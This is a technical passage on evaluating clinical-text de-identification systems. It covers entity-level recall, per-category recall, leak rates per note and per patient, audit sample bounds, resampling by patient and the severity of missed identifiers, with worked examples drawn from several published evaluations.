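The label does affect privacy if the hospital keeps some categories. Safe Harbor lets doctors' names stay, and a hospital that keeps them will release any patient's name that the system has labelled as a doctor's. Heider and Meystre found this error in two of their systems, MIST and NeuroNER, which had lower recall on patients' names than on providers' names partly because they mistook some patients for providers. Such a hospital should score the text it would release after applying its policy, rather than the spans the system detected.

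A wrong label also leads to a wrong surrogate. If a date is labelled as a name, an invented person replaces it, and the time between two events is lost. This reduces the note's research value, so label accuracy should be measured separately from removal. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports one figure for the characters removed under any label and another for the share of detected identifiers with the right label.

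### Counting an identifier as protected only if every mention is gone

Except for the searches of the whole output, all the rules so far score each mention of an identifier separately. But if a note names a patient four times and the system removes only three of those mentions, the reader still learns who the patient is.

In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), Pilán and colleagues therefore score entities instead of mentions. An entity is a person, place, date, number or other item that the text may mention several times. It counts as protected (a true positive) only if the system masks every token of every mention. Otherwise, it is a false negative. Entity-level recall is the share of entities that are protected.

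The benchmark reports this recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. The invented note about Maria Delgado shows the effect of both changes. If the doubtful words may stay, the note has nine identifier tokens, which form seven spans but only six entities because Millbrook appears twice. Suppose a system removes every identifier except the second "Millbrook", in "the Millbrook schools".

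| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token recall | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Span recall | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Entity recall, all identifiers | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Entity recall, direct identifiers (full name, record number, telephone number) | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Entity recall, quasi-identifiers (14 March, Millbrook, Ana) | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The gap between span recall and entity recall grows with the number of mentions. If a system finds each mention with probability r and its misses are independent, it protects an entity with k mentions with probability r^k. At r = 0.95, that is 81% for a name that appears four times and 60% for one that appears ten times. In practice, misses are correlated. A system that can't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time, and a system that searches the note for every copy of a name it has found once will tend to remove them all. Entity recall is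 therefore usually higher than r^k, but evaluators have to measure it because they can't calculate it from span recall.

Pilán and colleagues built the benchmark from more than a thousand cases of the European Court of Human Rights, which twelve law students annotated. People can reasonably disagree about which quasi-identifiers to mask, so the recall formula adds up the counts from each annotator. In the paper's example, two annotators marked a short passage about an application against Sweden. Both marked the case number and the applicant's name as direct identifiers. The first marked two quasi-identifiers and the second marked three. Presidio masked the name but left the case number, so its recall on direct identifiers was (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5. It also masked one of the first annotator's quasi-identifiers and two of the second's, for a recall of (1 + 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.6.

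The results on the benchmark's test cases show why the two kinds of identifier need separate scores.

| System | Ordinary recall | Entity recall, direct | Entity recall, quasi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 0.707 | 0.460 | 0.758 |
| General neural tagger | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.874 |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.916 |

Presidio found most identifiers but missed all the case numbers, which are public and lead straight to the applicants. The ordinary recall of 0.707 barely reflects this, because direct identifiers such as case numbers made up only 6.4% of the mentions that the annotators wanted masked. A system that missed every direct identifier and nothing else would still have a recall of about 94%. The general tagger did better partly by luck. Its settings masked any number with at least four digits, which included the case numbers, but it would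 have missed them if they had contained letters.

The same scoring rule can be used on clinical notes, although the scores from court cases don't carry over. The rule needs more annotation, because someone has to record that "Maria Delgado", "Mrs Delgado" and "Maria" refer to the same person. Pilán and colleagues linked identical strings automatically, and their annotators added 5,689 links by hand.

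A simpler version, called all-or-nothing recall, doesn't require such links. A webinar on text de-identification from ehealthinformation.ca defines it as the share of distinct identifier values in a document for which the system detected every occurrence. The assumption is that one exposed copy reveals as much as several. A drawback is that "Maria Delgado" and "Delgado" count as different values. If a system removes the full name wherever it appears but leaves one "Mrs Delgado", the full name still counts as protected.

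### DeidSharp, seven systems under one scorer

The rules matter most when someone compares systems, because papers use different rules on different notes. In November 2026, Burkin published an evaluation of his toolkit, DeidSharp. The evaluation scored every system with the same program on the same notes, and counted an identifier as found if the system removed any part of it, under any label.

The toolkit's recall-first version, or stack, combines the patterns, tagger and language model, and the precision-first stack leaves out the tagger. Burkin compared them with five open tools, none of which he tuned for these notes:

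- deid, the rule-based PhysioNet tool
- Philter
- the Stanford/Penn de-identifier, a neural tagger for radiology reports
- OpenAI Privacy Filter
- GLiNER multi-PII, a general tagger that accepts categories described in plain words

The notes came from two collections, one of intensive-care nursing notes with realistic replacements for the real identifiers, and the other of the discharge summaries that Burkin made by filling the blanks in already de-identified text. He split each collection by patient, developed his system on one half and reported results on the other. To check the scoring program, he ran deid on the full set of nursing notes and got the 59 misses that its developers had published.

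Burkin estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap over patients. The program drew patients at random, with replacement, until it had a sample as large as the original, recalculated recall, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Drawing single identifiers would have made the intervals too narrow, because a patient's notes repeat the same names and dates, so one unfamiliar surname can cause several misses that are not independent. The program used the same samples for every system, so Burkin could also calculate an interval for the difference between two systems.

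| System | Nursing notes, found | Nursing notes, missed (of 889) | Discharge summaries, found | Discharge summaries, characters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-first stack | 98.9% | 10 | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Precision-first stack | 96.5% | 31 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| deid, with its own lists for the nursing notes | 97.3% | 24 | 92.1% | 84.3% |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 35 | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 76 | 99.4% | 83.3% |
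| GLiNER multi-PII | 76.8% | 206 | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 597 | 28.8% | 29.8% |

On the nursing notes, the recall-first stack missed 10 identifiers and Stanford/Penn missed 35. The difference in recall is 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.4, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of patients. The stack also removed more ordinary text. Its lead over deid, which missed 24, is less certain, with an interval from 0.0 to 3.3 points. But deid's developers built it on these notes and included lists of local names, an advantage it wouldn't have at another hospital.

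Philter's results on the discharge summaries show the effect of the matching rule. When any overlap with an identifier counted as a match, Philter was the best system by far, missing 171 identifiers against 1,371 for the recall-first stack. But it left 16.7% of identifying characters in place, almost six times the stack's 2.9%, because it removed at least part of nearly every identifier but often left the rest. Some of the remaining text may be harmless, such as the punctuation in a date, but only a reader could tell. Still, a hospital that chose between these two systems by any overlap alone would pick the one that left more identifying text in place.

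Burkin wrote down four predictions before the final run, all comparisons with Stanford/Penn, and all four held. He acknowledges that he already knew how his stacks had performed on the same notes in earlier runs, which weakens this evidence. The comparison also favours DeidSharp because an AI assistant wrote the examples in DeidSharp's prompt from fictional versions of what the toolkit had missed in the development half, whereas the other tools were unmodified. All the notes come from one hospital, and none contains original identifiers. Burkin didn't report all-or-nothing recall, so the study doesn't show how often a system removed some mentions of a name and left others.

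### Why recall needs a figure for each category

The most useful result in the study comes from the discharge summaries, where Stanford/Penn found 73.8% of the identifiers and the recall-first stack found 95.3%. Stanford/Penn is not worse at everything, despite its lower recall here.

When Burkin filled the blanks, the surrounding words usually showed what had been removed. For example, a blank after "Dr." had been a clinician's surname. Other blanks had no such clue. He read a random sample of 100 of these, found that all had been names, and filled the rest with first names or surnames. These untyped names make up 44% of the identifiers in the reported half.

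| System | Typed identifiers found | Untyped names found | All identifiers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-first stack | 99.96% | 89.2% | 95.3% |
| Precision-first stack | 99.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Stanford/Penn | 99.3% | 40.7% | 73.8% |

All three systems found more than 99% of the typed identifiers. Almost all the difference between them comes from the untyped names, of which Stanford/Penn missed about 7,500. The overall figure of 73.8% therefore doesn't describe either group. Stanford/Penn might do almost as well as the stack in a hospital whose notes nearly always put a title before a name. If staff write bare surnames, it could leave more than half of those surnames in the text. The exact figures depend on how Burkin built the collection, because he drew the invented names from lists, and real names may be easier or harder to spot.

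"Untyped name" is not a category in Safe Harbor or in most annotation schemes. Burkin could separate these names only because he had filled the blanks himself. An evaluator with ordinary notes can do something similar by grouping names by whether a title or label appears nearby, or by whatever else seems to cause the misses.

Standard categories are informative too. The overall recall R is a weighted average,

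R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ,

where w is a category's share of all identifiers and r is its recall. A hospital that knows the recall for each category can put in the shares from its own notes, which it can't do with the overall figure. Posada and colleagues used this formula to explain why the recall of their tagger fell from 0.88 on the Stanford notes to 0.77 on the i2b2 notes. The different mix of categories had almost no effect. Lower recall within categories accounted for the fall, and hospital names contributed nearly as much to it as dates did (0.034 and 0.037), although dates were more than five times as common on the i2b2 notes. Recall on hospital names had dropped from 0.79 to 0.39. The team suspects unfamiliar local names and abbreviations but did not examine the misses.

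Recall by category can also show that a system with lower overall recall is better at finding an important type of identifier. On the i2b2 notes, an older Stanford tagger, AIMI v1, had an overall recall of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for the newer one. However, AIMI v1 found 94% of telephone numbers, while the newer tagger found 56%. For patients' names, AIMI v1 found 56% and the newer tagger 79%. AIMI v1's developers trained it on these same notes, so it may not have the same strengths on other notes, but a hospital would want to know about both gaps before choosing a tagger.

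Recall on a small category should be reported with an interval, or at least with the number of identifiers in the category. The newer tagger found 57% of the seven web addresses in the i2b2 notes, with an interval of 10% to 100%.

### Who is exposed, and how badly

Like token-level scores, even a strict span recall reported by category doesn't show how the misses are distributed across patients. Philter entirely missed 171 identifiers in Burkin's 494 discharge summaries, each of which is about a different patient. Those misses could come from a few patients or from more than a third of the patients.

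Recall on whole identifiers also does not show how much a reader could learn from what remains in the text. Scoring direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers separately helps, but it still treats all quasi-identifiers alike, even though the name of a large city reveals much less than the name of a small town like Millbrook.

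## Leak rates per note, per patient and per release

A leak rate is the share of notes, or of patients, with at least one identifier left after de-identification. A note with ten leaks counts the same as a note with one. Leak rates can be far higher than the share of identifiers missed, because each note has many identifiers, each patient may have many notes, and a single missed identifier is enough to count both the note and the patient as leaked.

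### How misses add up

The invented note about Maria Delgado has seven identifiers that must go. Suppose a system has a span recall of 99% and its misses are independent, meaning that missing one identifier doesn't change the chance of missing another. It removes any one identifier with probability 0.99, any two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and all seven with probability 0.99^7, or 0.932. The chance that at least one survives is therefore 6.8%. For recall r and n identifiers per note, the general formula is:

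Share of notes with a leak = 1 − r^n

For a patient with m such notes, the system has to remove all mn identifiers, so the exponent becomes mn. The table assumes 16 identifiers per note and 20 notes per patient.

| Recall | Notes with a leak | Leaking notes in a million | Patients with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56% | 560,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 149,000 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 16,000 | 27% |
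| 99.99% | 0.16% | 1,600 | 3.1% |

A million notes at 20 per patient cover 50,000 people. With 99.9% recall, about 13,700 of them would have at least one identifier left in the released text. A release of this size is practically certain to contain a leak. To have an even chance of leaking nothing, the system could miss no more than about one identifier in 23 million. Checking only whether the release contains a leak is therefore useless, and the hospital needs to know how many notes and patients are affected.

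Solving the same formula for recall gives r = (1 − p)^(1/n), where p is the chosen leak rate. Keeping leaks to 1% of notes requires 99.94% recall at 16 identifiers per note, and keeping them to 1% of patients requires 99.997%.

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) includes a calculation of this kind for search queries shared under the EU's Digital Markets Act. If each query contained only one identifier, a recall of 88.14% would meet the study's risk threshold. A note with 16 identifiers would need a recall of 99.2% to have the same chance of a leak. The study also describes a recall of about 95% as a practical benchmark for clinical notes, but at that level more than half of notes with 16 identifiers would leak at least one.

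The number of identifiers per note varies widely between collections. Posada and colleagues counted an average of 7.4 in the Stanford notes and 20.9 in the 2014 i2b2 notes, and the cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues studied have about 53. At 99% recall, the formula gives leak rates of 7%, 19% and 41%. A hospital with long, detailed notes can't rely on a leak rate from a hospital with short ones, even if recall is the same at both.

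Rorris and colleagues tested Morpheus, a Greek system, on 500 synthetic notes, and their results can be used to check the formula. With a recall of 96.59% and 15.9 identifiers per note, the formula predicts a leak rate of 42%, and the observed rate was 42.0%. One close match doesn't show that misses are independent, because departures from independence can cancel out.

### When misses cluster

When a system repeatedly misses the same unfamiliar surname, its leaks fall in fewer notes. A template can instead spread leaks more evenly than chance would. For example, if every discharge letter has a footer that the system can't read, each letter gets one miss.

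A system with 99% recall misses 160 identifiers in 1,000 notes that have 16 identifiers each. If those misses fill entire notes, only 10 notes leak. If no two misses share a note, 160 notes leak. In general, for notes with n identifiers each and recall r, the leak rate lies between 1 − r and n(1 − r), which here means between 1% and 16%. The independence formula gives 14.9%, close to the maximum. So when recall is high, the true leak rate per note can be much lower than the formula suggests if misses cluster, but only slightly higher if they are spread out.

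The leak rate is also a little lower when notes contain different numbers of identifiers. If half the notes have 2 identifiers and half have 30, the average is still 16, but the expected leak rate at 99% recall is 14.0%. To avoid the error that comes from using the average count, an evaluator can calculate 1 − r^n for each note and average the results.

*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) gives a real example of mild clustering. The notes describe animals but contain dates, places, and the names of owners and veterinary staff. Averaged over five training runs, one model found 90.3% of the 1,569 identifiers and missed about 152. For the 1,085 notes that contained identifiers, the formula gives a leak rate of 13.7%, while the reported results imply that about 131 notes leaked, or 12.1%.

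Clustering matters more for the per-patient leak rate, which the formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate. Suppose 5% of notes leak and every patient has 20 notes. If the leaks are independent, 64% of patients have at least one leaking note. If all the leaks come from patients with unusual names, and every one of their notes leaks, only 5% of patients are affected. But if each patient has exactly one note from a department whose template makes the system miss identifiers, every patient has a leak. A hospital that wants to know how many patients are exposed should therefore sample patients and check all of their notes.

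### Which notes and patients to count

Brundage reports a leak rate of 3.50% for the veterinary model, calculated over all 3,750 test notes. Of those notes, 2,665 had no identifiers to leak, and the rate among the remaining 1,085 is 12.1%. The 3.50% figure is the chance that a randomly chosen note in the release has a leak. For a hospital where nearly every note names someone, 12.1% is the better guide because it counts only notes with identifiers.

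The same study shows that a higher F1 can come with a higher leak rate. Brundage added synthetic notes to the training data and varied how many of them contained identifiers. Span F1 was highest, at 0.888, when none of them did, because the model made fewer wrong deletions, but the leak rate was 3.39% of all notes. The leak rate was lowest, at 3.09%, when all the synthetic notes contained identifiers.

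A limit on leaks also needs a denominator, such as identifiers or notes. *Automated De-Identification, Consistent Obfuscation, and Regulatory Grade Validation* describes a system that processed two billion patient notes and had to keep the prevalence of PHI below 5%, both in aggregate and per record. In general, if each note has 16 identifiers, a 5% limit on surviving identifiers would allow 56% of notes to leak. A 5% limit on leaking notes would require 99.7% recall and would still allow 100 million leaking notes in a release of two billion.

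Evaluators also have to decide which missed identifiers count as leaks. In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) calculated one leak rate for all identifiers and another for only the critical ones, such as names, telephone numbers and customer numbers. They tested 14 configurations on 500 images of business documents, and even the best left critical identifiers on 96.8% of the pages that had any. Letting GPT-5.5 crop and enlarge the images raised its F1 for locating identifiers from 0.090 to 0.249 but lowered its critical leak rate only from 99.0% to 96.8%.

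When nearly every page leaks, the leak rate is a poor measure of how much a system has improved. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues therefore also counted the critical identifiers left on each leaking page, and the average ranged from 5.3 to 8.7 depending on the system. Their results are weak evidence about clinical notes, since many errors came from boxes that didn't fit the text in the image. But counting the identifiers left is useful for notes too, because it distinguishes a note with one missed date from a note where the system removed almost nothing.

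### Fifteen detectors on four collections

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, measured leaks by mention, document and patient on the same output. They ran 15 detectors, including rules, neural taggers, two clinical de-identification tools and eight large language models, on four collections:

- CARDIO:DE, 400 German discharge letters
- the 1,268 court judgments of the Text Anonymization Benchmark
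- OntoNotes, 5,994 documents of news and other genres in English, Chinese and Arabic
- Enron, 58,636 emails from the former energy company

Each collection had three versions: the unmodified text, one with surrogates and one with placeholders. The surrogates and placeholders replaced the same spans, so any identifier the detectors missed remained in both altered versions.

To measure leaks, the team combined 13 detectors and removed whatever any of them flagged. They left out two language models that were far slower and didn't improve detection. The results below use the team's terms, "sensitivity" for token recall and "specificity" for the share of non-identifying tokens left in place.

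| Collection | Sensitivity for people's names | Specificity | Documents with a surviving name | Chance that a given person is still named in a given document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | 0.9998 | 0.8686 | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | 0.05% |
| Court judgments | 0.9958 | 0.8504 | 47 of 1,268 (3.7%) | 0.83% |
| News and other genres | 0.9352 | 0.9318 | 790 of 5,994 (13.2%) | 5.43% |
| Emails | 0.9906 | 0.6235 | Not reported | 1.60% |

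The last two columns differ because most documents mention several people. Each person mentioned in a court judgment has a less than 1% chance of still being named in it, but almost 4% of judgments still name somebody.

In the discharge letters, the system left one of 2,800 mentions of people in place, which exposed one of 270 patients. When the team counted every type of identifier the system was meant to replace, 38 letters (9.5%) and 36 patients (13.3%) still had at least one left, so nearly every leaking letter belonged to a different patient.

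The per-letter and per-patient leak rates are close only because this collection has about 1.5 letters per patient. If each patient had 20 letters, and each letter had an independent 9.5% chance of leaking, 86% of patients would have at least one leak.

Removing everything that any detector flagged also removed 13% of the ordinary tokens in the discharge letters and 38% of those in the emails. The effect on at least one research task was smaller than these figures suggest. A program that extracts medications scored 0.371 on the original letters and 0.346 after the team substituted surrogates for everything that any of the 15 detectors had flagged.

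A hospital could keep some of that text by removing only what at least two detectors flag. Maier and colleagues tested this on the emails. They also measured linkage there, using a test in which an attacker compares the words around each person in different emails and tries to pick out the right person from 3,697 candidates.

| Emails | Sensitivity for people's names | Correct person ranked first |
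|---|---|---|
| Unmodified text | Not applicable | 71.98% |
| Any of 13 detectors | 0.9906 | 0.93% |
| At least two detectors | 0.8310 | 5.09% |
| All detectors | 0.0443 | 25.51% |

Requiring two detectors to agree raised the number of names left in the text from 152 to 1,816 and made linkage more than five times as successful. Even with all 13 detectors, an attacker who could train on labelled examples ranked the correct person first 3.94% of the time, compared with 0.03% by chance. Some of the risk therefore comes from the surrounding words, and a leak rate doesn't include it.

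The team tried two other attacks. One matched the most frequent surrogates to the most frequent names on a public list. It identified nobody in any collection, and the only names it got right were those the detectors had missed. In the other, a language model had to choose the right name from ten candidates. On court judgments, it was right 11% of the time with surrogates, little better than chance, and 34% with placeholders, possibly because it had memorized the published judgments. On the discharge letters, which are not public, it did no better than chance with either surrogates or placeholders.

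In *The Text Beside the Image*, a newsletter post about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that hospitals should "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement". The email results support this. Maier also says that pseudonymising clinical text with enough detectors "has become very safe". This fairly describes the result for names in the discharge letters, but it is hard to reconcile with leaks of other identifiers for 13.3% of patients unless those leaks were harmless.

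The discharge letters are also an easier test than a real release. The team inserted invented identifiers into letters that had already been de-identified, so the evaluation covers only those identifiers and is weak evidence of how the system would handle real patients' names. The system also left all dates in place by design, and the leak rates ignore them. Dates make up 84.7% of the identifier tokens in the letters, so under Safe Harbor nearly every letter would probably count as leaking. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the dates could help identify patients and that a hospital would have to shift them before release.

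The linkage results for the letters are also weak evidence of safety. Even on the unmodified letters, the attack ranked the correct person first for only 2.73% of queries, partly because more than half of the people appear in just one letter. The near-zero result after replacement mostly reflects how little there was to link beforehand.

Pooling can also hide differences between languages. On OntoNotes, sensitivity for all identifiers was 0.989 in English, 0.868 in Chinese and 0.614 in Arabic. A hospital with notes in more than one language should therefore calculate a leak rate for each.

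### What a clean sample can show

Nobody can read every note in a large release, so hospitals have people check a sample. The University of California, San Francisco has used a version of Philter to release more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and Muenzen, 2023) describes that version. According to *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, an external audit found no remaining identifiers in any of the 17 HIPAA categories other than dates. The audit estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk of re-identification, which could be almost 700 people.

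An audit that finds no leaks is more reassuring when it checks more notes. If a share p of all notes leak, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large.

| Notes checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaking notes this allows in a million |
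|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is the highest leak rate reasonably consistent with the sample, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be much lower. If 0.5% of notes leak, for example, a sample of 300 will still contain no leaks about 22% of the time.

If the reviewers find leaks, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for one leaking note, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. One leaking note in 300 therefore raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. Correcting that note doesn't bring the bound back to 1%, because the release presumably contains others like it. If the hospital changes the system, it needs a new sample to show that the change worked.

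*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on cancer notes from two Japanese hospitals. The system replaces every character with an asterisk, then restores only medical terms, dates and other text it classifies as safe. Reviewers read 400 of the processed notes and found no apparent direct identifiers. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the share of notes containing one is 0.75%, or about 290 of the 38,841 documents in the set. If each of those came from a different patient, about 8% of the 3,689 patients would be affected.

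Even that bound is only approximate because the sample was not a simple random one. Mochizuki and colleagues chose how many notes to sample from each cancer type based on its number of patients, not its number of documents. Prostate cancer has more patients than rectal cancer (296 and 206) but fewer documents (1,994 and 2,337), so the audit covered a larger share of the prostate notes. If leaks are more common in the notes of patients with long records, the audit could understate the rate. The reviewers also looked mainly for direct identifiers, so the result doesn't cover quasi-identifiers such as the dates the system kept.

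The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every leak. If they catch only 80% of leaking notes, the bound for 300 notes with no leaks found rises from 1% to 1.25%.

A hospital can convert a bound on the share of notes that leak into a bound on the share of patients exposed by multiplying it by the number of notes per patient. This allows for the worst case, in which every leaking note belongs to a different patient. With 20 notes per patient, finding no leaks in 3,000 notes gives an upper bound of 2% of patients. Sampling patients directly gives a bound that doesn't depend on how leaks are distributed. For a bound of 1%, reviewers would have to find no leaks in the complete records of 300 patients, or about 6,000 notes. Reading only one note from each of the 300 would give a bound for notes, not patients.

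### Why intervals should resample patients

Confidence intervals for recall and leak rates usually come from a bootstrap. The evaluator has to choose whether to resample tokens, notes or patients, and this choice can change the interval a great deal.

Philter missed six name tokens at UCSF, all belonging to one person. A bootstrap over tokens would treat them as six unrelated events and give a 95% interval of about 2 to 11 missed tokens. A bootstrap over patients gives about 0 to 18. About 37% of its samples leave that person out and so contain no missed names, while others include the person two or three times and contain 12 or 18 misses. The wider interval is the right one, because the test shows only that one patient in the sample had a name the system couldn't handle.

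For the SHIELD notes, Posada and colleagues resampled whole documents 2,000 times. This keeps misses in the same note together but treats two notes about the same patient as unrelated. Burkin avoided that problem in the DeidSharp evaluation by resampling whole patients. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests AI decisions on long patient records, uses the same method and specifies that each result must be divided by the total number of cases in that sample, which varies because some patients have more cases than others.

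Evaluators can estimate in advance how much they would understate the variance of the leak rate by ignoring which notes come from the same patient. If each patient contributes m notes and the correlation between leaks in the same patient's notes is ρ, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of unrelated notes. With 20 notes per patient and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, so 6,000 notes from 300 patients estimate the leak rate about as precisely as 1,250 unrelated notes.

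A bootstrap can't give a useful upper bound when the sample has no leaks, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The hospital has to use the 3/n rule instead, where n is the number of independent observations. Suppose reviewers find no leaks in 300 notes, 20 from each of 15 patients. If a patient's notes tend to leak together or not at all, the sample is closer to 15 independent observations than to 300. The exact upper bound is then about 18% instead of 1%.

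## How serious each missed identifier is

Error severity is how much a particular leak helps someone identify the patient. Recall and leak rates measure only how often a system misses an identifier, so two systems with the same leak rate can put patients at very different levels of risk.

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 1,000 notes, and both leave one identifier in each of 50 notes, a leak rate of 5%. The first system leaves the hospital's name, which narrows the search to everyone the hospital has treated. The second leaves the patient's telephone number, and anyone who dials it may reach the patient.

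Severity in this sense is separate from the harm that follows once a reader knows who the patient is. A surname is equally identifying in a note about a sprained ankle and a note about an abortion, but the consequences differ. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) uses "severity" for those consequences and rates them from 1 to 4, based on the type of information and the specific value, separately from the likelihood of re-identification.

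The annotators of *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* also made the two judgements separately, first deciding whether a detail could identify the person and then whether it was confidential, such as a religious belief or a health condition. Only 3.4% of the mentions in TAB's court cases were confidential, but almost everything in a clinical note would be, so a shorter list is more practical for hospitals. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) studies what a language model trained on notes might disclose. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues worked with a clinician to choose six diagnoses whose disclosure could do substantial harm: HIV, abortion, depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. A hospital could use such a list to select notes for extra checks.

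### What Morpheus left in 500 Greek notes

In October 2026, Rorris and colleagues classified every leak in their evaluation of Morpheus. The evaluation used 500 discharge notes (300 from cardiac surgery, 100 from cardiology and 100 from nephrology). Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the notes and marked the identifiers in them. The notes described fictional patients but used real hospitals, towns and page layouts. Two clinicians then corrected every note without seeing each other's changes. They disagreed about only 31 annotations, which were settled by a senior author who had helped to develop Morpheus.

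The finished reference had 7,937 identifiers that Morpheus had to remove and 6,747 clinical items, or probes, that it had to leave unchanged. Morpheus leaked 271 of the identifiers under the strict rule, which counts a leak if any part of an identifier survives.

| What the leak concerned | Leaks | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The institution | 199 | 180 (36.0%) |
| The patient, including complete values | 72 | 52 (10.4%) |
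| The patient, complete values only | 3 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Anything | 271 | 210 (42.0%) |

Of the 199 institutional leaks, 197 came from the letterhead of the hospital that had discharged the patient, with 139 revealing its name and 58 its address. The other two were the names of referring hospitals. In 108 of the 141 name leaks, only a fragment of the name remained.

The 72 leaks linked to the patient included 55 partial dates, mostly a month and year in the patient's history, and 14 fragments of home addresses, three of which included the house number. The other three leaks were complete values: two relatives' telephone numbers and a companion's surname. No patient's own full name, telephone number, date of birth, hospital number or social security number remained in any note.

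The 42.0% leak rate therefore makes Morpheus look worse than it is, but the 0.6% rate leaves out some leaks that matter. Safe Harbor doesn't allow the month of a date to remain, and a street with a house number may identify a family. The companion's surname was also more revealing than its label suggests, because it was the feminine form of the patient's family name. A reader who sees "Papadopoulou" can work out that a male relative is probably called Papadopoulos.

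After de-identification, a separate program scans the text for anything shaped like an identifier and flags any note where it finds one for a person to review. It flagged 2 of the 271 leaks (0.7%), but those were the two telephone numbers. If the reviewer removed both, only one note in 500 would still contain a complete value linked to the patient. The program has no list of hospitals, so it wasn't designed to catch most of the other leaks. But it also missed two postcodes and three street addresses, which it was supposed to catch.

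The damage to clinical text was uneven too. Morpheus altered 190 of the probes, and 143 of those were drug names or eponyms (medical terms named after people). It preserved 99.9% of diagnoses but only 80.2% of eponyms. A study of drug treatment would therefore lose more than the overall rate of 2.8%.

The main weakness of the evaluation is that the notes are synthetic. Notes written by a language model may be tidier than doctors' notes, and systems can score better on synthetic text than on real notes. Three of the 500 notes (0.6%) still contained a complete identifier value, but even for notes exactly like these, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 1.6%.

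### Ways to score severity

The simplest way to account for severity is to sort identifiers into tiers and report the leaks in each. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, the paper on PhysioNet's deid, divided identifiers into "critical" and "non-critical" ones. Recall was 96.7% for all identifiers and 96.1% for the critical ones. The split added little information because the critical tier covered everything on the HIPAA list, from full names to dates. Finer tiers are more useful. Heider and Meystre, for example, consider patients' names more revealing than providers' names, and providers' names more revealing than hospitals' names.

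In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues (2026) rated the risk of each type of identifier in Australian child protection reports. They rated names, addresses and telephone numbers as high risk, dates as medium to high, and schools, hospitals and reference numbers as medium. On 100 test reports, their system found 92% of the 7,464 names and 62% of the 52 hospitals. It therefore missed about 600 names and about 20 hospitals, so most of its misses were high-risk identifiers.

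A single tier still includes very different leaks. The names missed in the child protection reports included surnames, nicknames, and the names of social workers and a pet. The ratings also assumed that only vetted researchers would read the reports. Rare events that could identify a family had the lowest rating, "residual", and the team left them in the text and relied on access controls. In a public release, the same events could be among the most serious leaks.

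A person can instead judge each leak in its context. Meldau, Bista and colleagues did this in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024), using reports of suspected side effects sent to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Their system left at least part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one. An expert judged that the leak could identify someone directly in one report and in combination with other details in two. Identification was unlikely in the other ten because the leaked text was something like a pair of initials or a first name. In three of the 13, the text may not have been a name at all (one example was "Person A").

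A leak occurred in 18% of the reports with names, but only 4% had one that the expert considered identifying. The expert was one of the paper's authors and worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Even a small gain in recall can matter. Adding rules to the system raised recall only from 87% to 88%, but it caught one of the leaked surnames. It also lowered precision from 55% to 26%.

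Reading every leak is practical when there are 13 of them, but a larger evaluation may need a formula. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the numbers of leaks in each category, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and N is the number of notes, then:

Weighted leaks per note = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) / N

The weights can come from a judgement about each category or from how rare each value is. Rarity is often expressed in bits, as log₂(1/p), where p is the share of people who have that value. Each bit halves the number of candidates. The following table assumes that the patient could be any of a million people in a small state, so it takes 19.9 bits to single out one of them.

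| Detail left in the note | People who share it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 500,000 | 1.0 |
| Hospital | 20,000 | 5.6 |
| Town | 5,000 | 7.6 |
| Surname | 100 | 13.3 |
| Telephone number | 2 | 18.9 |

Bits can be added if the details are independent. The surname and the town together give 20.9 bits, which is usually enough to identify one person, although neither is enough alone. Adding the bits for the hospital and the town would overstate the risk because they are not independent: people tend to use a nearby hospital.

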